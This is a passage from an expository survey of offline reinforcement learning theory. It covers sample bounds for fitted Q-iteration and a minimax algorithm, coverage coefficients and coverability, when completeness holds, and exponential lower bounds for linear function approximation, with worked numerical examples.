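Here ν′ is the distribution one step after ν when the next action is the one with the highest value under either f_{k−1} or Q*. This rule is a policy, even though no algorithm acts this way, so ν′ is admissible and the same coefficient C applies. Applying the inequality repeatedly, back to the first round, gives the series 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to at most 1/(1−γ). The error left from the initial guess is at most γ^k·V, which goes to zero as k grows. In the example, the distance to Q* is at most 0.032 after many rounds.

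**The greedy policy acts on these errors at every step.** In any state it visits, the policy can lose only as much as f_k misjudges the optimal action and the chosen action. Adding both misjudgments over the discounted future multiplies the bound by 2/(1−γ). If e is the regression error on the data, the final loss is at most

2√C·e/(1−γ)²

plus the vanishing remainder. The regression error of 0.001 has grown to a possible loss of 0.63, out of a largest possible return of 10. The factor resembles the one in the old worst-case bound, but e is now an average error that regression can control, and √C is the price of using it.

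### The number of samples in the bound

Combining these steps gives the main guarantee of Chen and Jiang for FQI. If the class is complete and the coefficient is C, then with probability at least 1−δ the policy comes within ε·V of the optimal return after enough rounds, provided that n is of order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

The loss contains the factor 1/(1−γ)² and the regression error shrinks as 1/√n, so n grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. The accuracy ε is a fraction of the largest return. An absolute accuracy of α on returns means ε = α(1−γ), so for fixed α, n grows with the sixth power of the horizon.

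Take C = 10, a class of one million functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithm is 16.8, and the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁸ samples, up to a constant factor. Changing one number at a time gives the following:

| Setting | Samples, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Base case | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| C = 20 | 3.4 × 10⁸ |
| One trillion functions | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| ε = 0.01 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.7 × 10¹² |

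Using a million times as many functions requires less than twice the data, while a horizon ten times as long requires ten thousand times the data. With the proof's explicit constants, the base case needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ samples, so the formula is impractical for planning a dataset. It is still valuable because it depends on the number of states only through C and grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the horizon.

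When completeness holds exactly, the loss in this bound shrinks as n^(−1/2). According to Chen and Jiang, two 2008 analyses, one by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos and one by Munos and Szepesvári, obtained only n^(−1/4) in closely related settings. Halving the loss takes four times as much data at the newer rate and sixteen times as much at the older one.

The improvement comes from bounding the noise in the regression more carefully. An inequality that depends only on the range of the losses, such as Hoeffding's, gives a squared error of order n^(−1/2), and so an error of order n^(−1/4). Chen and Jiang use Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance. When a candidate is close to Tf_{k−1}, the two functions have nearly the same loss on every sample, so the difference between their losses has low variance. The regression can then distinguish much closer candidates, and the squared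 error shrinks like 1/n.

Munos and Szepesvári's earlier work allowed infinite classes and had already discussed the possibility of the faster rate. Chen and Jiang acknowledge similar earlier results for FQI and present the fast rate as new for the minimax algorithm. When completeness fails slightly, their bound regains a term of order n^(−1/4), which depends on the size of the violation and never dominates the other terms.

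### Why the data must cover the learned policy

The proof requires the data to cover both the optimal policy and the policy that the algorithm outputs. A short argument by Jamieson for problems with a fixed number of steps shows why. The loss equals the gap between the optimal return and the learner's estimate, plus the gap between that estimate and the learned policy's actual return. The first gap is at most the sum of the underestimates, measured against the Bellman update, along the path of the optimal policy. The second is the sum of the overestimates along the path of the learned policy, minus any underestimates there.

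Suppose a learner must choose once between a well-recorded action with value 0.5 and a rare action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The rare action appears once in the data, with a reward of 1. The learner estimates the optimal action's value exactly but overestimates the rare action's value by 0.9, so it chooses the rare action and loses 0.4 in expected reward. With a hundred such rare actions, each recorded once, at least one will almost certainly have a recorded reward of 1. Because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, and large overestimates persist for poorly covered actions.

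The learned policy depends on the data, so nobody can check in advance that the data will cover it. Jiang and Xie explain that an assumption stated beforehand must therefore include every policy the algorithm might produce, which is all-policy coverage. An algorithm that estimates the return of each policy in a set and picks the highest has the same problem. Later, pessimistic algorithms instead picked the policy with the highest guaranteed value, so they need coverage of only one good policy.

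### The minimax algorithm and its second class

FQI uses one class for two purposes: it supplies the candidates for Q* and the answers to the regressions. The minimax algorithm separates them. Let L(g; f) be the average over the data of

(g(s,a) − r − γ · max over a' of f(s',a'))².

The algorithm chooses the f in F that minimizes

the maximum over g in G of L(f; f) − L(g; f).

The first term is the naive squared loss, which contains the squared Bellman error and an unwanted variance term. For each f, the maximization finds the g that best fits the same targets. If G contains Tf, the loss of this best fit approaches the variance term, so subtracting it leaves only the squared Bellman error. In the earlier example with states x and y, the true values score 0 and the wrong values score 0.125, so the method selects the true values.

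If G lacks Tf, the loss of the best fit in G is too large, so the algorithm subtracts too much and underestimates f's error. In the one-state problem with actions left and right, suppose F contains the zero function (0, 0) and the correct function (9, 10), and the data include both actions equally often. The targets for the zero function are 0 and 1, so its naive loss is 0.5. If G is the same class as F, the best fit to these targets is the zero function itself, and subtracting its loss leaves a score of 0. The correct function also scores 0, so the algorithm cannot choose between them. If G instead contains (0, 1) and (9, 10), the zero function scores 0.5, the correct function still scores 0, and the algorithm selects the correct function.

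This G has only two members, yet it contains Tf for every f in F. No finite class that includes the zero function is complete on its own, but a separate G only has to contain the result of applying T once to each candidate.

Chen and Jiang prove that, when G equals F, any function FQI settles on also solves the minimax problem, and FQI oscillates forever if the best minimax score is above zero. The minimax algorithm always has a solution on a finite class, but finding it can be much harder than running a series of regressions. Jiang and Xie note that linear classes allow a closed-form solution when the algorithm evaluates one given policy, but it is less clear whether the computation is feasible for neural networks.

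The sample bound has the same form as for FQI:

n of order C · ln(|F||G|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

If G also has a million members, the earlier base case rises from 1.7 × 10⁸ to about 3.1 × 10⁸. The theorem also assumes realizability, which means that Q* is one of the candidates. Because Q* has zero Bellman error, the selected candidate must have a small Bellman error.

The rest of the proof is shorter than for FQI because it involves one function instead of a sequence. Let b be the candidate's Bellman error on the data, and let D be the candidate's largest distance from Q* under any admissible distribution. The inequality used for FQI becomes D ≤ √C·b + γD, so D ≤ √C·b/(1−γ).

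### Measuring coverage through the function class

The coefficient C compares probabilities and ignores the function class. It therefore guards against every conceivable error, including errors that no function in the class could produce. Chen and Jiang observe that the FQI proof uses coverage only to bound differences of the form f − Tf′, with f and f′ in F. One can define C as the smallest number for which

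‖f − Tf′‖²_ν ≤ C · ‖f − Tf′‖²_μ

holds for all such pairs and all admissible ν, and the theorem remains true.

The new coefficient can be small even when the old one is infinite. Suppose a million states fall into ten groups, all states in a group behave alike, and the function class gives each group one value per action. With two actions, there are twenty combinations of group and action. If the data are spread evenly over these combinations, the new coefficient is at most 20, even if most individual states never appear. The old coefficient is infinite if any policy reaches a state missing from the data.

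Jiang and Xie apply the idea to estimating the return of a given policy π. The operator T^π uses the policy's own action instead of the maximum over actions, so the Bellman error is f − T^πf. Their first coefficient is the largest ratio, over f in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under π to that on the data.

In a linear class, every function is a weighted sum of d features of the state-action pair. If the class is complete, T^πf is also linear, and so is the Bellman error, so the data only have to cover the directions in feature space that π uses. Suppose half the data come from a pair with features (1, 0) and half from a pair with features (0, 1), while π always visits a third pair with features (0.6, 0.8). The density ratio is infinite because the third pair never appears in the data. But if the Bellman errors on the two recorded pairs are a and b, the error on the third is 0.6a +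 0.8b. Its square is at most a² + b², which is twice the mean squared error on the data, so the coefficient is at most 2.

For d features, the general form of this bound is the largest value of

(uᵀΣ_π u) / (uᵀΣ_D u)

over all directions u. The matrices Σ_π and Σ_D contain the average products of pairs of features under the policy and in the data. The ratio is large if the policy varies strongly in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

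For a linear class with d features, there is always a distribution over at most d(d+1)/2 state-action pairs that keeps this ratio at or below d for every policy. Jamieson shows this using Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on the design of experiments. With 100 features, 5,050 pairs are enough to keep the ratio at or below 100, however many states there are. A learner with a simulator can query those pairs, but an offline learner is limited to the pairs already in its dataset.

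The second coefficient of Jiang and Xie is smaller still. The error in the estimated return depends on the average Bellman error under π, where positive and negative errors can cancel, so their coefficient compares the square of this average with the mean squared error on the data. In the linear case, the data only need to cover one direction, the policy's average feature vector. If a policy splits its time equally between two state-action pairs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), data from a single pair with features (0.5, 0.5) are enough, because a linear error at the midpoint equals the average of the errors at the other two points.

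Errors of +1 at one end and −1 at the other cancel at the midpoint, so the estimated return is correct even though the value function is wrong at both pairs. Jiang and Xie point out that a guarantee for the value function itself needs the stronger, squared form of coverage.

These weaker coverage requirements in the linear case all rely on completeness. Without it, the Bellman error of a linear function may not be linear in the features, so knowing the error in every feature direction does not determine it at a state-action pair missing from the data.

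### What a sufficiency proof leaves open

These proofs need each assumption at a particular step, but learning can still succeed when an assumption fails. The two-state example from the 1990s violates completeness, yet FQE converges there to the correct answer under some data distributions. Learning can also succeed with fewer samples than the bound requires. In the one-state problem with "right" in 10% of the data, C is 10, but fifty samples include both actions with probability above 99%. A learner that knows there is only one state can then work out the best policy exactly.

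Between 2003 and 2010, the concentrability requirement weakened from a limit on every transition to a limit on an average of squared density ratios, and later definitions took account of the function class. Each weaker condition that still gave a guarantee showed that the stronger one had not been necessary.

Chen and Jiang's minimax proof needs coverage only for differences of the form f − Tf, whereas their FQI proof needs it for f − Tf′ for every pair f and f′. They could not extend the weaker condition to FQI, and they say it is unclear whether this reflects a real difference between the algorithms or only a limit of the proof technique.

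## Chen and Jiang's 2019 analysis: are the conditions necessary, and when do they hold?

By 2019, theorists had proved that coverage and completeness are enough. They knew much less about whether a better algorithm could do without these conditions, or whether interesting problems satisfy them. Chen and Jiang call these the questions of necessity and naturalness. They answered both questions for coverage. They also found problems in which completeness holds, but they could only conjecture that realizability is too weak to replace it.

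### A tree that no dataset covers

Some coverage is necessary, since no algorithm can learn the value of an important action that never appears in the data. Chen and Jiang regard this failure as trivial because it comes from a badly chosen dataset. They proved that learning can be impossible even with the most favorable data distribution.

Their example is a tree from Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford's *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016). The learner starts at the root, and each action always leads to its own branch. After H steps, where H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) rounded down, the learner reaches one of |A|^H leaves, where |A| is the number of actions. One leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the reward is 0. The learner is given everything about the tree except which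 leaf is better.

With two actions and γ = 0.95, H is 20 and the tree has 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Discounting reduces a leaf's reward to about 36%, so the better leaf still makes a difference to the value at the root.

A sample from an ordinary leaf gives almost no information about which leaf is better. The task is therefore the same as finding the best of a million slot machines by playing them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that, with K machines, any method that makes fewer than K/(70ε²) plays will pick a wrong machine with probability at least 1/3 on some instance. For this tree and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 1.5 million plays.

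The bound applies even to a learner that chooses each play based on all earlier results. Chen and Jiang use this to extend the bound to offline learning. Because the transitions are known and deterministic, an exploring learner can imitate any offline one. It draws a state and action from μ, goes to that state, takes the action and records the result. After n repetitions, it runs the offline algorithm on the records. The lower bound therefore applies to every combination of a data distribution and an offline algorithm.

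Realizability and completeness both hold. The class F contains the optimal value function of every possible tree, one for each position of the better leaf, so ln|F| is 20 · ln 2, or about 14. The class G contains the result of applying each tree's Bellman operator to each function in F, so ln|G| is at most 28. Neither class gives the learner any information beyond the description of the tree. If γ rises to 0.99, the horizon grows to 100 and ln|F| to about 69, but the number of leaves grows to about 10^30. So the required number of samples is not polynomial in the number of actions, the horizon, ln|F|, ln|G| and 1/ε.

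This does not contradict the upper bounds for FQI and the minimax algorithm, because those bounds depend on C. For every leaf there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, but the data probabilities of all the leaves add up to at most 1. In the tree with a million leaves, some leaf has a data probability of at most one in a million. C is therefore at least a million for any dataset, so assuming a small C restricts the environment as well as the data.

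In the theorem, an adversary chooses which leaf is better after the data distribution is fixed. If half the data came from the better leaf, a learner could easily identify it, even though C would still be at least a million. So the proof shows that a guarantee needs some restriction beyond realizability and completeness, but it doesn't show that the data must cover every policy.

### Problems in which good coverage is possible

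Munos had already found small examples with a manageable C, such as the chain walk. Chen and Jiang wanted a broad family of problems like those used in experiments, and they found one in simulated mazes. The agent is in one of a few cells but sees only a camera image, which the environment generates at random from the current cell. The images are the states of the MDP, and there may be far more of them than any dataset could contain, so spreading the data evenly over them could make C enormous.

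Chen and Jiang prove that a much better distribution always exists, with C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. In a maze with 25 cells and four actions, C is at most 100, however many images there are. They assume that the current image contains everything relevant to predicting the future.

The reason is that a policy can influence how often the agent is in each cell, but not which images a cell produces. If ν(z) is the probability of being in cell z at some time step, the probability of seeing image s is

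ν(s) = Σ P(s|z) · ν(z), summed over the cells z.

Suppose the images in the data come from all 25 cells equally often, so that μ(s) is the average of P(s|z) over the cells. Since no ν(z) can exceed 1, ν(s) is at most 25 · μ(s). If the data also contain the four actions equally often in every state, the ratio ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) is at most 4 · 25 = 100.

It may be impossible to visit all cells equally often, so the full proof builds μ from distributions that policies can produce. It treats each such distribution over cells as a vector and selects the vectors that span the largest volume. Every other vector is then a weighted sum of the selected ones, with weights between −1 and 1, because if a weight were outside that range, swapping that vector in would increase the volume. An equal mixture of the r selected distributions therefore gives every image at least 1/r of the probability that any policy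 gives it, and r is at most the number of cells.

For instance, suppose there are two cells and policies can produce only the distributions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The pair that spans the largest volume is (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7), and their equal mixture is (0.65, 0.35). The largest ratio of a policy's probability for a cell to the mixture's probability for that cell is 0.7/0.35 = 2.

The same argument works for low-rank MDPs, in which each transition probability P(s'|s,a) is a sum of d terms, each the product of a number that depends on (s,a) and a number that depends on s'. Jiang and Xie state that for any set of policies, some data distribution keeps C at or below d times the number of actions. With d = 20 and four actions, this bound is 80, however many states there are.

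These results guarantee only that a good distribution exists. A hospital's records may follow a very different one, and collecting data from the good distribution would require knowing which policies to run.

### Coverability

The best coefficient that any data distribution could achieve depends only on the environment and the set of policies. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, named this quantity coverability. They allow a separate data distribution for each time step and define it as

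C_cov = the minimum over μ of the largest ratio ν(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where the largest ratio is over all policies, time steps and state-action pairs.

They also give a formula for coverability that does not involve data. For each time step, the formula adds up, over all state-action pairs, the highest probability with which any policy can reach the pair at that step. Coverability is the largest of these sums. The formula holds because, if a distribution μ has coefficient C, no policy reaches a pair (s,a) with probability above C · μ(s,a). Since the values of μ add up to 1, the sum is at most C. Conversely, a μ proportional to the highest reaching probabilities has a coefficient equal to the sum.

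In the one-state problem with the actions left and right, some policy takes each action with certainty, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the coefficient for evenly split data. At the last level of the tree, the sum is about a million. Coverability is low when policies cannot differ much in where they go. For example, if there are 1,000 state-action pairs and noise prevents every policy from reaching any one of them with probability above 0.5%, the sum is at most 5.

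Some kinds of irrelevant complexity also do not increase coverability. Xie and colleagues prove this for rich images that the learner sees instead of the underlying states, and for a changing background that is part of the state but that the agent cannot affect, such as traffic outside a window in the maze. A policy could link the agent's position to the traffic by turning left whenever a red car passes, but coverability would still be at most the number of cells times the number of actions.

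Their main theorem concerns online learning. If the function class is complete and C_cov is small, an existing algorithm called GOLF learns efficiently without knowing the distribution that achieves C_cov. GOLF keeps every candidate value function whose estimated Bellman error on past data is small, follows the greedy policy of the candidate that promises the highest return, and adds the result to its data. Over T episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the optimal return is of order

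H · √(C_cov · T · ln|F|),

up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T. Each large mistake requires a visit to state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely reached, and low coverability limits how often that can happen.

So the tree is hard offline for the same reason that it is hard to explore. But Xie and colleagues also show that several weaker kinds of coverage, including coverage of only one good policy, can be enough for offline learning, though not for online exploration.

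Chen and Jiang had proposed a different online counterpart to C, called Bellman rank. It is the smallest d for which the average Bellman error of any candidate f under any policy π is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for π and one for f. Later work weakened this analogy. Xie and colleagues found that Bellman rank can be arbitrarily large in problems with irrelevant backgrounds, even though coverability is small in them. Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that a low Bellman rank does not make offline learning efficient under the standard coverage conditions and data format. Their guarantee requires a further kind of coverage and pairs of samples from the same randomly drawn policy, and they showed that efficient learning is impossible if either requirement is dropped.

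### When completeness holds

Chen and Jiang describe exactly when completeness holds for one type of function class. The learner divides the states into groups, and F contains every function with values in the range of possible returns that, for each action, assigns the same value to all states in a group. With this class, FQI does the same computation as a learner that estimates rewards and transitions between groups from the data and then runs value iteration in the estimated model.

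They prove that such a class is complete if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation, a concept researchers had studied for decades. This means that any two states in the same group have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

If the grouping is a bisimulation and f is constant on groups, then (Tf)(s,a) depends only on the reward and the probabilities of the next groups, so Tf is also constant on groups. Conversely, suppose the grouping is not a bisimulation. If two states in a group have different rewards for some action, T maps the zero function to the reward function, which the class cannot represent. If only the transitions differ, let f have the highest possible value on the groups that one state reaches more often than the other, and zero on the rest, so that Tf differs between the two states.

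Realizability is a much weaker requirement on a grouping than completeness. Suppose states s₁ and s₂ form a group, and each has one action with no immediate reward. The process always moves from s₁ to X and from s₂ to Y. X and Y belong to different groups but both have an optimal value of 5. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 4.5 in both s₁ and s₂, so a shared value causes no error. But if f gives X the value 10 and Y the value 0, then Tf is 9 at s₁ and 0 at s₂. The best shared value is 4.5, which is wrong by 4.5 at both. Completeness fails because it requires Tf to be equal at s₁ and s₂ for every candidate f, including those with the wrong values for X and Y.

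Small violations have limited effects. Suppose that, within a group, rewards differ by at most ε_R and the probabilities of moving to each next group differ by at most ε_P in total. Chen and Jiang show that the largest error in representing any Tf is then at most ε_R/2 + γ·ε_P·V/4, where V is the largest possible return. In the example, ε_R is 0, ε_P is 2 and V is 10, so the bound is 4.5.

Low-rank MDPs provide another example. Suppose the reward is also linear in the d numbers that describe each state-action pair. For any function f at all,

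(Tf)(s,a) = φ(s,a) · (θ + γ · Σ ψ(s') · max over a' of f(s',a')), summed over the next states s',

where φ(s,a) is the vector of these numbers, ψ(s') is the corresponding vector for the next state and θ is the vector of reward weights. The bracket is a fixed vector once f is given, so Tf is linear in φ. The class of linear functions of φ is therefore complete, apart from technical limits on the size of the weights. Jiang and Xie add that the learner need not know φ exactly. If it has a set of possible feature maps that includes the right one, it can combine all their linear classes into one class, which is still complete.

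Low-rank structure therefore makes completeness hold for a suitable class and makes good coverage possible. It is a strong assumption about the dynamics, however.

### Why a class of models gives completeness for free

Completeness is easy to satisfy if the learner starts with candidate models of the environment instead of candidate value functions. Let M be a finite set of MDPs that includes the true one. Chen and Jiang construct two classes from it:

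- F contains the optimal value function of every MDP in M.
- G contains every function that results from applying the Bellman operator of one MDP in M to the optimal value function of another or the same one.

Since the true MDP is in M, its optimal value function is in F, and applying its Bellman operator to any f in F gives a function in G. Realizability and completeness therefore both hold, so the learner can run the minimax algorithm. With 1,000 models, F has at most 1,000 members and G at most a million, so ln|G| is at most twice ln|M|. The algorithm's sample bound then holds with ln|M| in place of ln(|F||G|), up to a constant factor. Model-based learning with good coverage thus needs only one representation condition, realizability of the model class.

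Jiang and Xie describe a way to build a single approximately complete class. The learner starts with a class of value functions, applies the Bellman operator of every model to every member, adds the results to the class, and repeats this about as many times as the effective horizon. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most |M| + 1, so the logarithm of its size grows at most linearly with the number of rounds.

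Choosing a set M that contains the true environment may be much harder than choosing a set F that contains Q*. In the maze, a full model must give the probability of every camera image, whereas a value function assigns one number to each image and action. The theorem is also information-theoretic, so it gives no practical way to search a very large set of models.

The result also makes it harder to prove that realizability of a value class is not enough. A standard lower bound uses a family of problems whose size is exponential in some quantity, as the number of trees is exponential in the horizon, so the logarithm of the family's size is only proportional to that quantity. The bound must hold for every algorithm, including one designed for this family. That algorithm can use the family as its set M, and if C is small, it needs only a polynomial number of samples. The tree avoids this problem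 only because its C is also exponential.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out a similar obstacle for families with only deterministic transitions. The naive squared loss has no variance term for these families, so minimizing it succeeds with coverage and realizability alone. A hard family must therefore include random transitions.

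### Hiding the identity of states

In practice, people who use value functions usually have no set of candidate models, so Chen and Jiang looked for a formal way to prevent a learner from exploiting such a set. They built on an idea from Sutton and Barto's textbook that *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) had extended to arbitrary function classes.

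The idea is to hide the states and show the learner only each state's value profile, which is the list of values f(s,a) for every candidate function f in F and every action a. If F has two functions and there are two actions, each state appears as four numbers, and the learner can't distinguish two states with the same four numbers. FQI can run under this restriction because it uses states only to evaluate candidate functions. A learner that counts transitions between individual states can run only if every state has a different profile.

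Sutton and Barto's two processes with identical data show that value profiles may not determine the Bellman error, but their example uses a function class that is not realizable. Chen and Jiang tried to construct a similar example with a realizable class and found that this is impossible in a small problem with evenly spread data. They prove that if F is realizable and every state-action pair receives a fair share of the data, an algorithm that sees only value profiles can learn a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ.

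The algorithm treats all states with the same profile as one state, estimates a model of the merged states and computes that model's optimal policy. Since Q* is one of the functions in F, states with the same profile must have the same optimal values. Merging them therefore preserves Q*, even though it may distort the dynamics.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose s₁ and s₂ have the same profile, and 30% of the data for the merged state come from s₁ and 70% from s₂. The estimated model then moves to X with probability about 0.3 and to Y with probability about 0.7, which is wrong for both s₁ and s₂. But X and Y are both worth 5, so the merged state's value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 whatever the proportions in the data. In general, the one-step lookahead with Q* gives the same number for every state in a merged group, so any weighted average of these numbers is also correct.

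This grouping is not a bisimulation, so the function class it defines is not complete. FQI with this class still approaches Q* as the amount of data grows, which is consistent with Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result on state aggregation.

The theorem's sample bound grows with the number of states, so it is not useful when there are too many states to visit. The theorem also assumes data on every state-action pair, whereas a finite C guarantees data only on pairs that some policy can reach. A proof that realizability is too weak would therefore have to use a growing state space or uneven data, and could not rely on hidden identities alone.

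### The conjecture

After ruling out two general proof strategies, Chen and Jiang stated the missing lower bound as a conjecture. It concerns families of MDPs that share states, actions and a discount factor. The learner is given the class F of the optimal value functions of all MDPs in the family, and it sees states only through their value profiles. They conjectured that for some family, no such learner can succeed on every MDP in it with a number of samples polynomial in C, ln|F|, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ.

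Foster and colleagues settled the question in 2021 by proving that coverage and realizability are not enough. Their proof uses a family of MDPs that grows exponentially with the number of states but has only two value functions.

A proof of the conjecture, together with the result for model classes, means that model-based and value-based learning differ fundamentally in the offline setting. Given good coverage, realizability is enough for a set of models but not for a set of value functions. Sun and colleagues had already shown a similar gap for online exploration.

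Even so, another assumption might work in place of completeness. Chen and Jiang mention requiring that the regression step not enlarge differences between functions, as in Gordon's work on averaging methods. They also mention giving the learner a second function class that contains a different kind of object, such as the state distributions that policies visit. Each alternative raises the same questions as completeness about whether the assumption is necessary and whether it holds in problems that people care about.

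## Lower bounds with linear features: covering every feature direction is not enough

Chen and Jiang's conjecture was about arbitrary function classes. In 2020, researchers began to prove lower bounds for linear classes, replacing concentrability with a weaker condition that is standard in linear regression. Under that condition, realizability is not enough for any algorithm.

### Covering every feature direction

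In a linear class, each state-action pair has a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(s,a) with norm at most 1. Each candidate function has the form f(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), so the learner only has to find the d weights in θ.

The usual coverage condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, the average of φφᵀ over the data, to be well above zero. This eigenvalue is the smallest average of (u·φ)² over unit vectors u, so the condition means that the data cover every feature direction. If the d-dimensional features have length at most 1, the eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/d, because the averages in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1.

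In ordinary regression with a realizable class, this condition lets a learner predict even at pairs that never appear in the data. If the estimated weights are off by a vector Δ and the smallest eigenvalue is λ, the mean squared error on the data is at least λ|Δ|², while the squared error at any single pair is at most |Δ|². The squared error at any pair is therefore at most 1/λ times the mean squared error on the data. With eight features and the best possible coverage, that factor is 8.

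The same calculation shows that feature coverage is enough for the earlier guarantees on complete linear classes. The new lower bounds apply to linear classes that are realizable but not complete.

### An error that doubles at every step

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies undiscounted problems with H steps. It assumes that every policy's value function is linear in the d-dimensional features and that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, its maximum, at every step. It proves that an algorithm may still need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

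With d = 8 and H = 10, their construction has ten levels, one per time step, each with four ordinary states and one special state. We can call the two actions "switch" and "stay". From an ordinary state, switching leads to the special state of the next level, and staying leads to the corresponding ordinary state of the next level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state.

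Each of the eight ordinary state-action pairs on a level has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the other seven. The special state has ½ for each of the four "switch" features and 0 for the rest, so any linear function gives it half the sum of the four switching values. Those four values are equal, because switching gives no reward and always leads to the special state on the next level. The special state is therefore worth twice as much as switching on its own level, and twice as much as the special state on the next level.

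Small rewards in the special states make these doubled values correct. Every policy's value function is linear, because actions make no difference in the special states and each "stay" pair has its own feature.

Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where the reward is +1 or −1 at random with mean r₀. In one version of the problem, r₀ is 0 and every state has value 0. In the other, r₀ is 1/1024, so the special state on the last level has value 2/1024, the one on the level before has value 4/1024, and the one on the first level has value 1. The process starts in the first-level special state, so a useful estimate must distinguish a value of 0 from a value of 1.

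The data contain the eight ordinary pairs in equal proportions, which gives perfect feature coverage, but they never include a special state. The only evidence comes from flips of a coin on the last level, which comes up +1 with probability 0.5 or 0.5005. Distinguishing these probabilities takes about 1024² (a million) flips in a problem with 50 states. With 20 levels, it takes about a trillion flips.

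With 10,000 tuples per level, FQE's average reward for each pair on the last level is off by about 0.03. The estimate for the last special state is off by about the same amount, because four independent errors partly cancel. One level earlier, all four switching pairs take their targets from that special state, so they share its error and nothing cancels. The linear function then doubles the error when it extrapolates to the special state on that level. After nine doublings the error is about 14, while the true value is 0 or 1. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

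The theorem extends to learning a policy. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering the construction, so the learner must estimate the construction's value to choose well.

No single policy would produce this dataset, since a policy that switches also visits special states. Wang and colleagues give a variant in which one fixed policy collects all the data. That policy visits the special states but never takes the actions there that matter to the policy under evaluation. The required number of samples is still exponential in H. However, this variant assumes a linear value function only for the policy under evaluation. The lower bound also cannot hold for every policy, because the data always suffice to evaluate the policy that collected them.

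### Two states and unlimited data

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a much simpler example for discounted problems. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward r at every step. The single feature equals γ in A and 1 in B. The data come only from A.

With γ = 0.9, B has value 10r and A has value 9r, so the weight θ = 10r gives both values correctly. The feature's average square in the data is 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. But every tuple is the same move from A to B with reward 0, so the data are the same whatever r is. The value of A could be anything from 0 to 9, and more data from A would not narrow the range.

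The Bellman equation has the same problem. At A it requires 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 · θ, which is true for every θ, so FQE keeps its initial weight.

This version has no decisions, so it concerns policy evaluation. To show that a learner may also be unable to identify the optimal action, Amortila, Jiang and Xie add a third state, C, and a second action in A that leads there. C also repeats forever, with its own unknown reward r′. The two actions in A have features (γ, 0) and (0, γ), while B and C have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If r = 1 and r′ = 0, the first action is worth 9 and the second is worth 0. Swapping the rewards swaps these values but leaves the data unchanged.

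With unlimited data, a learner could solve Wang and colleagues' problem by finding the last level's weights exactly and then working backwards. A discounted problem has no last level to start from. Amortila, Jiang and Xie leave open whether this reflects a fundamental difference between the two settings. For discounted problems, *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a lower bound that is at least exponential in d and becomes infinite when the smallest eigenvalue is γ²/d, as in the example with A and B.

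The small gap between 0.81 and 1 does not cause the failure. Suppose two states with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to B with zero reward, and B has features (5/9, 5/9). If γ = 0.9, the weights (9r, 9r) give the correct values for all three states. Data split evenly between the first two states have the best possible feature coverage but contain no information about r.

### Letting the learner choose its data

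In these examples, a few samples from the missing states would solve the problem. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a better dataset always exists. An oracle chooses the data, knowing the learning algorithm and the family of possible MDPs but not which one is real. It may choose any n state-action pairs, or a set of policies to run, but it must choose them all in advance. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for every chosen pair, as if it had unlimited samples there.

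Zanette proved that some families with linear value functions still require exponentially many pairs, roughly (1/(1−γ))^d. The precise lower bound is smaller, but it exceeds ten trillion pairs for d = 21 and γ = 0.99.

One such family has three states: a start, an intermediate state and an end. At the start, a safe action gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a of length at most 1 with no negative entries, and its features are the entries of a. Each environment in the family has a hidden direction w of length 1. Taking action a at the start leads to the intermediate state with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the episode. The same vector actions are available in the intermediate state.

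In one version of the MDP, an action gives a reward of a·w − γ if a·w is greater than γ, and no reward otherwise. The optimal value of each vector action is then a·w, which is linear, and the best action is w, with a value of 1. In the other version, vector actions never give any reward, and the safe action is best. The two versions differ only for actions with a·w above γ. At γ = 0.99, a vector of length 1 must be within about 8 degrees of w to meet this condition. The number of regions this size needed to cover every possible w grows exponentially with the dimension. If the data include no actions in the region around w, the learner has to guess which version it faces, and a wrong guess loses at least ½ in value.

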